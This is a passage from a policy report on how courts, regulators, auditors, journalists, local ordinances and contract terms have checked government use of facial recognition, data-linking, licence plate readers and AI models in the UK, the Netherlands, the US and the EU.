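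Database searches, which compare a stored image with police photographs, have received less scrutiny than live cameras. The ICO audited five forces and found better compliance for live scanning than for database searches, but concluded that the forces still needed significant improvements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Bridges probably explains part of the difference, because it concerned only live scanning and forces rewrote the rules that the judges had criticised. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. It is too early to say how many they will carry out.

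On 4 November 2026, the government promised a law specifically on facial recognition. Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would be allowed to use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Six years earlier, the Bridges judges had noted that South Wales Police had no such rule. The example the judges gave was stricter, requiring reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. William Webster, who currently oversees police biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and who would judge if a technology was acceptable. As of 17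 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament, but it had already spent £11 million to triple the number of police vans with live facial recognition.

### The end of SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Councils and national agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to link their records on people in a neighbourhood, including data on work, housing, debts and benefits. A central bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and ran a risk model. The ministry then examined the people the model flagged and could pass their names to investigators. It did not routinely tell the people flagged, and it kept the model secret so that fraudsters couldn't learn to avoid it.

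Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. In February 2020, The Hague District Court found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government wouldn't reveal how the model worked, so nobody could check whether it was accurate or discriminated against people in poor neighbourhoods. This secrecy was a large part of why the government lost, whereas in American national security cases secrecy often protects the government from lawsuits.

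The court held that the SyRI legislation had no binding force, which left the system without a legal basis. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* describes the result less precisely, as an order to stop using SyRI. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

The judgment brought a lasting end only to SyRI itself, not to the practice of linking records to find suspects. In 2022, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that Dutch agencies had kept using an adapted version of SyRI's methods in poor neighbourhoods. In 2024, the Dutch Senate passed a law that critics call "Super SyRI". It took effect in 2025 and lets four partnerships of public bodies, some of which work with private companies, combine and analyse data to fight serious crime and fraud. The law has safeguards that SyRI lacked, such as committees that advise each partnership on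 whether its work is legal.

### Federal face searches in the United States

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can demand information but can't order an agency to change. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), it surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen of them used face recognition systems from outside the federal government, such as those of Clearview or state police forces. Thirteen of the 14 did not track which outside systems their employees used. Officials at one agency first told GAO that its employees used none, then polled the employees and found they had run more than 1,000 searches.

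The GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven agencies in the Justice Department and DHS. Between October 2019 and March 2022, the agencies ran about 63,000 searches on four outside services, plus others that some agencies couldn't count. About 60,000 of the counted searches took place before the agency running them required any training. The FBI had recommended a course to its staff, but only 10 of the 196 people with access to one service had completed it.

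The agencies have been slow to act on the GAO's advice. In 2016, the GAO made six recommendations about the FBI's own face searches, and three years later the FBI had fully carried out only one, on auditing how staff used the system. In its 2021 review, the GAO asked each of the 13 agencies to track its use of outside systems and assess the risks, and nearly all agreed. By April 2023, two of the seven agencies in the later review required training.

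DHS went further in September 2023 with a directive that barred officers from acting on a face match alone. The directive came out the same month as the GAO's second review, so the review can't have been its only cause. The directive didn't last, and Wired reported in 2026 that DHS had approved the Mobile Fortify app after abandoning its own privacy rules. ICE now reportedly treats the app's matches as definitive.

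A regulator with binding powers can do more about untracked systems, though not necessarily sooner. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Met staff opened about 500 accounts between March 2023 and September 2024 on Auror, a private platform that shops use to share footage and reports of shoplifting. The Met had never approved it. The accounts were free, as Clearview's trials had been, and retailers encouraged officers to join. Staff uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026. The Met must comply with the notice, but it came two years after the period the ICO examined.

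### What sets off formal oversight

Formal oversight often starts because someone outside government finds a problem. Journalists have succeeded most when they gave an overseer specific facts to check. The Guardian's details about Unit 8200 led Microsoft to cut off some services. New Scientist published DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free in 2016, before the ICO ruled against the hospital. Reporting on the Minab school has been just as specific, but the people who could act on it control the investigation.

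Requests and lawsuits for public records produce better evidence than anonymous sources, but often too late to affect the outcome. The New York Times got the full Kabul investigation only after the Pentagon had closed the matter. The Intercept's lawsuit revealed what the Pentagon's AI agreements cover, but there is no sign so far that it has changed any of them.

Employees can persuade a company to withdraw from a project, but they can't stop a government from hiring another company. Google left Project Maven after its staff protested, but Palantir took its place. Similar protests did not persuade Google to give up Project Nimbus.

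An office that controls spending can act earlier than a court, regulator or auditor. The London mayor's policing office blocked the Metropolitan Police from awarding Palantir a £50 million contract. Palantir sued and has since settled, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. Stopping a contract before it begins avoids the need to recover data or replace software that staff rely on.

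### Evidence from wider studies

These cases are the ones that attracted attention, so they can't show how often oversight works. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked were a leading reason, often alongside criticism from campaigners, press investigations or lawsuits. Outside pressure may therefore succeed most easily against systems that officials no longer value. Police value live facial recognition highly, which helps to explain why the Bridges ruling improved the rules without reducing the technology's use.

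The study includes only systems that stopped, so it can't give a success rate either. Researchers would need a reliable list of the systems in use to calculate one. In March 2025, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the government's public register of algorithms had only 33 entries. The ICO's five police audits are more systematic than a collection of scandals, but they measure compliance with data protection law, not whether anyone's treatment improved.

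| Mechanism | Case | What changed | Did it last? | What it needed in order to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling on police rules | Bridges | South Wales Police limited watchlists and locations, and had the software tested | Yes, but scanning expanded | Open use of the cameras, and a duty to check for bias |
| Court ruling on legislation | SyRI | The system ended | Yes, but similar data-linking returned | A government that had to justify a secret model |
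| Court order limiting data sharing | Medicaid records and ICE | The court narrowed what ICE could receive | The health agency broke the order within days | A way to trace and delete every copy |
| Court ruling for a supplier | Anthropic in California | Civilian agencies could use Claude again | Open to appeal; the Pentagon's separate ban stands | Access to the government's internal reasons |
| Lawsuit by private parties | Clearview in Illinois | The company gave up most private customers | Yes, since 2022 | Large damages and assets within the court's reach |
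| Regulators' fines | Clearview in the EU | No payment and no known deletion of the database | No change to last | Assets or managers within reach |
| Regulator's ruling | DeepMind and the Royal Free | The hospital reviewed its legal basis and commissioned an audit | Yes, until Google closed the app | A hospital willing to cooperate |
| National auditor | GAO reviews | Some agencies began to require training | Partly; DHS later dropped its own rules | Agencies willing to act, or pressure from Congress |
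| Journalism | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft stopped hosting the calls | Yes at Microsoft, but the archive reportedly moved | Specific leaks, and contract terms that allowed a cut-off |
| Records lawsuit | The Pentagon's AI agreements | The public learned some of the terms | No known change in conduct | Someone with the power to act on the documents |
| Employee pressure | Google and Project Maven | Google left the project | No; Palantir took over and Google later dropped its pledge | A customer with no other supplier |
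| Control of spending | Palantir and the Met | The mayor's office blocked the contract | Too early to tell | A veto before the contract began |

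## What can be written into law and contracts beforehand?

The London mayor's policing office could stop Palantir's contract because the police needed the office's approval before signing. Procurement rules, local ordinances and contract terms can also set conditions before a public body hands over its data or comes to depend on a product. These conditions do little good unless someone checks compliance, and evidence of compliance is scarce.

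### Federal buying rules in the United States

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), on how agencies should buy AI. It requires contracts to "permanently prohibit" suppliers from training "publicly or commercially available" AI on an agency's non-public data, or on the purchased system's answers, without the agency's explicit consent. Like OpenAI's promise about GenAI.mil, this rule may not cover a model built only for the government.

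Contracts must also keep down the cost of changing supplier, for example by requiring the supplier to hand over data and models in a form that another company can use. They must let the agency keep testing the system after buying it. The agency has to run its own tests on data that the supplier should not be able to see. This stops the supplier from training its model on the answers, which it could do with the benchmark datasets the Pentagon agreed to supply.

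The memorandum doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, to AI that forms part of a national security system, or to common commercial products such as word processors. This leaves out much of the military and intelligence work that outsiders know least about. The memorandum covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older ones only when an agency renews or extends them. Contracts must provide for extra risk checks on "high-impact" uses, but the agency decides which uses those are, and DHS decided that ELITE was not one.

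There is little evidence on how well agencies comply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four departments and agencies, but all the contracts it analysed predated the memorandum. It found that none of the four was systematically recording what it learned from buying AI, such as which terms on data rights had worked, because their own policies didn't require it. All four agreed to change those policies. One of them, the General Services Administration (GSA), was supposed to build the website where agencies share such lessons. The website is open only to the executive branch, so outsiders won't be able to use it to check contracts.

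### The GSA's AI clause

The GSA drafted a standard clause for its own contracts, which many other agencies use to buy software. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. It would give the government ownership of everything officials type into a model and everything the model produces, and ban suppliers from using any of it to improve their models. Suppliers would have to log each time an employee looked at government data and let the government see the log.

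The draft also gave the government a licence to use the product for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so the rule was apparently aimed at usage policies and added filters rather than refusals learned in training. The draft would have extended the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand to civilian agencies.

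Companies objected to the draft's licence, its broad scope and its ban on foreign components, which covered even open-source data and research, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The GSA published a new version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version limited the licence to the work defined in each contract and to the product's commercially available features. The new version also kept the ban on training and protected suppliers' trade secrets. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but said developers who publish their models' weights could not meet some of the duties. Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule.

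The GSA issued a final version in late September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a change to the agency's buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" is gone, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the EFF said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what that phrase means, and worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose models' answers they dislike.

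One useful addition protects "government usage context", meaning records of use that reveal how the government works. If an agency's staff suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one foreign port, the supplier could learn something sensitive from the pattern even if it kept no documents. The March draft used the phrase without defining it.

Under the GSA's AI contract clause, suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours, and they show compliance mainly through subcontractors' written assurances and records of their own checks (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). So the clause depends heavily on companies reporting themselves. The government's automated tests can detect a model that has become less accurate, but not a copy of the data on a supplier's server.

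### Local surveillance ordinances

About two dozen American cities and counties have ordinances that require the local council to vote in public before an agency acquires surveillance technology. Before the vote, the police typically have to publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a policy on who may use it, for what, and how long they will keep the data. Each year the police report on how they used the technology, what it cost and whether anyone broke the rules. Santa Clara County in California passed the first such law in 2016.

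Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance covered technologies the city already had. The council took about five years to review them, while the police went on using them, and approved almost all of them. Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft studied the ordinance in 2019 and pointed out that cities had not designed these laws for algorithms, although many surveillance tools contain them. A report could therefore describe a camera in detail but include little about the software that interpreted its pictures. The ordinance also didn't stop a Seattle detective from searching with Clearview, which the city had never approved.

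Oakland passed a stronger version in 2018, under which a commission of residents examines each proposal before the council does. In 2021 the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city over its police licence plate readers, alleging among other things that the police had not produced the required reports. But the commission can only advise, and in December 2025 the council approved a new contract for plate readers against its advice.

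San Diego passed its surveillance ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that the police had been using streetlight cameras that the city had bought to study traffic. In 2023, the city's privacy board opposed a plan for new streetlight cameras with license plate readers, but the council approved it anyway. The city also had hundreds of existing tools to review, so it gave itself more time, and in early 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance so that fewer tools needed review. The reporting requirement did lead the police department to disclose that a wrong setting had let outside agencies search its plate data thousands of times.

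San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, but officers got around the ban at least five times by asking other forces to run searches for them, the Washington Post reported in 2024. In March 2024, voters approved a measure that lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city approves a policy for it.

These ordinances have produced far more public information than most of the federal arrangements, but they have seldom stopped a purchase that the police strongly wanted. Counting rejections would understate their effect, because before a vote police may drop a plan or shorten how long they will keep data. Their biggest limitation is that a city can regulate only its own agencies, and the data can be passed to organizations outside its control.

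### Flock's licence plate network

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and record the plate, make, colour and other details. In August 2025 it had cameras in more than 4,000 American communities, according to MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*. Flock normally deletes the records after 30 days.

Each police force chooses whether to share its license plate records with particular forces, with its whole state or with the whole country. Every force that joins the national search can look through the records of all the others. An officer enters a plate number and a reason, and the system logs both. If a council in Illinois forbids its police to help with deportations, the ban does not bind an officer in Texas who can search the same cameras.

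In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Some of the cameras were in Illinois. IPM Newsroom's *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* explains that a 2023 state law bars agencies from sharing license plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. The Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit.

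The auditors sampled 12 local forces. They found that Flock lacked proper safeguards on data sharing and that US Customs and Border Protection had been able to search Illinois data under a pilot programme. Flock's leaders had not known about the pilot, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. Microsoft had similar trouble with its Israeli subsidiary, but in Flock's case an outside auditor with a clear legal rule found the problem.

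Giannoulias called the sharing a clear violation. Flock's spokesperson, Holly Beilin, told the Illinois Times that the border agency might have been investigating human trafficking or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement. That is possible, since the audit showed that the agency had access to the data but not how agents used it. But to avoid this uncertainty, Illinois requires an out-of-state agency to promise in writing that it won't use the data for a banned purpose.

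Flock paused its pilots with the border agency and Homeland Security Investigations nationwide. *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted the company had "communicated poorly" and had not created distinct permissions in its system. Flock has since labelled federal agencies as federal and removed them from statewide and national searches, so a local force has to choose to share with each one. It also blocks searches that mention immigration or abortion in states that ban such searches, but an officer can get past this filter by typing a vague reason such as "investigation".

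Evanston and Oak Park, two Chicago suburbs, ended their contracts, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Austin had already let its plate reader programme lapse that June. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Santa Cruz, California, followed over the winter. In February 2026, Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras after its police chief found that federal agencies had been able to search some of its data in 2024 without the city's permission.

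Cancelling a contract with Flock was not always simple. The company took down most of its cameras in Evanston, then put them back up without permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras. Cancelling also protects residents only inside their own city, because a neighbouring town's cameras still record them when they drive through.

University of Washington researchers reported in October 2025 that Border Patrol had searched the Flock data of at least ten local police forces in Washington State that had not knowingly given it access. At least eight others had shared their data with it directly. Flock's new permissions address the unknowing access but not the direct sharing. They also don't stop a local officer from running a search as a favour to a federal agent, a practice 404 Media found in thousands of logged searches.

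Police say they need the network because suspects drive across city limits. In December 2025, after a gunman killed two students at Brown University, police in Providence used Flock's cameras to trace a rental car that a witness had described, which helped them identify the suspect. Without a shared network, detectives would have had to call each town in turn. A 2019 study by Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum found that large police forces that bought many plate readers seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies. Flock claims that its technology helps solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States, but its employees wrote the study behind that figure.

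Police have a strong argument for searching for a specific car in a serious investigation, but this doesn't require letting thousands of forces search without anyone checking the reason first. Flock could require a case number and a second officer's approval for searches outside the state, except in emergencies. This would probably preserve most of the benefit.

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police in all member states from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must have passed a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency,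 police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete the results if the application is rejected. British police do not need a judge's approval to use live face recognition.

The act also bans companies from building face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Clearview's business closely fits that description, but a new ban doesn't give regulators any assets to seize.

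Other rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets benefits or asylum, or that search recorded video for a face. Before using such a system, a public body must assess how it could affect people's rights. It must then enter the system in an EU database with a summary of the assessment. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a section only regulators can see. The British register of algorithms had few entries because departments could neglect it with little consequence. EU regulators will be able to fine companies for ignoring these duties, though each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

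None of this is in force yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were not ready, and companies would have struggled to show compliance without them. For people already subject to these systems, the delay means at least 16 more months without a required assessment.

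Hungary is an example of why the delay matters. In March 2025 its parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Many lawyers said this broke the ban on live identification, because attending a march is not a serious crime. The government could reply that police compare photographs afterwards, and the EU has postponed the rules on that. The march went ahead in June, and police said they would not penalise people for attending.

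The act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It therefore doesn't cover a company that supplies such a system to an intelligence agency. M-25-22 also leaves out national security systems. If police use the same system for ordinary crime, the act applies to that use, but it can be enforced only if someone knows about it.

### Terms worth putting in a contract

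Since national security is largely exempt from these laws, contracts matter most there.

A tamper-resistant log would help with cases like the Minab strike, where investigators need to know a model's inputs and outputs. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every code that follows. The agency could rewrite the whole chain, so someone outside the agency has to hold a recent code. The code reveals practically nothing about the records, so a court or even the supplier could hold it for a classified system. Estonia protects health records this way. DeepMind announced a similar log for hospital data in March 2017, during the Royal Free investigation, but there is no public sign that it came into regular use. Such a log proves only that nobody altered the entries, so an officer could still enter a false reason for a search.

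Audit rights address the problems Microsoft had when it relied on what its own staff told it and Anthropic had when it could not check how the Pentagon used Claude. Agencies' right to test their suppliers' products is now standard under M-25-22. A supplier's right to check on the government is much rarer, and the only prominent example, OpenAI's, is blacked out. It also matters who pays the auditor. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes how cloud companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who check their security for the government. The customer could pay the assessors instead and recover the cost through a lower price.

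A deletion clause needs to cover trained models as well as files. The GSA's March draft required suppliers to delete all government data and any model customised with it, including backups, and to certify in writing that they had done so. The Federal Trade Commission showed that this is workable in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Written certification is weak evidence, though. ICE found more copies of the Medicaid file a day after it thought it had dealt with the problem, so a contract should limit copying from the start and require every export to be logged.

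The NHS would have benefited from an exit plan before it had to give Palantir two more years. EU law already requires banks to have one for their most important technology suppliers. The plan should state what the old supplier must hand over, how long it must keep the service running and at what price. Moving one hospital to another system early in the contract would show what breaks, which is a better test than any document. Agencies should be especially careful with cheap offers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their models for $1 for a year. An agency that builds its work around such an offer has a weak bargaining position when the price goes up.

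The two sides could agree on a public version of the contract before they sign, with a reason for each deletion. That would have prevented the argument over whether OpenAI promised "minimal refusal rates". NHS England published its Palantir contract in 2023, but about 70% of the pages were blacked out at first. A duty to publish therefore needs a limit on what the parties can remove and an outside party to rule on disputes.

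That person would need a security clearance for classified work. For decades, Britain has had an independent reviewer of terrorism laws who sees secret material and publishes reports. It has also tried an arrangement closer to what an AI contract would need. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei for security flaws. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearances, while a board led by a senior British cyber security official oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported publicly that it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. Paying for the centre evidently didn't get Huawei a favourable verdict, probably because the government controlled the board.

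DeepMind set up a weaker version in 2016, a panel of independent reviewers for its health work. The panel published critical reports and commissioned a security audit, and it ended after Google took over the health team. No public contract for a frontier model on a classified network provides for a reviewer whom neither the agency nor the company can dismiss.
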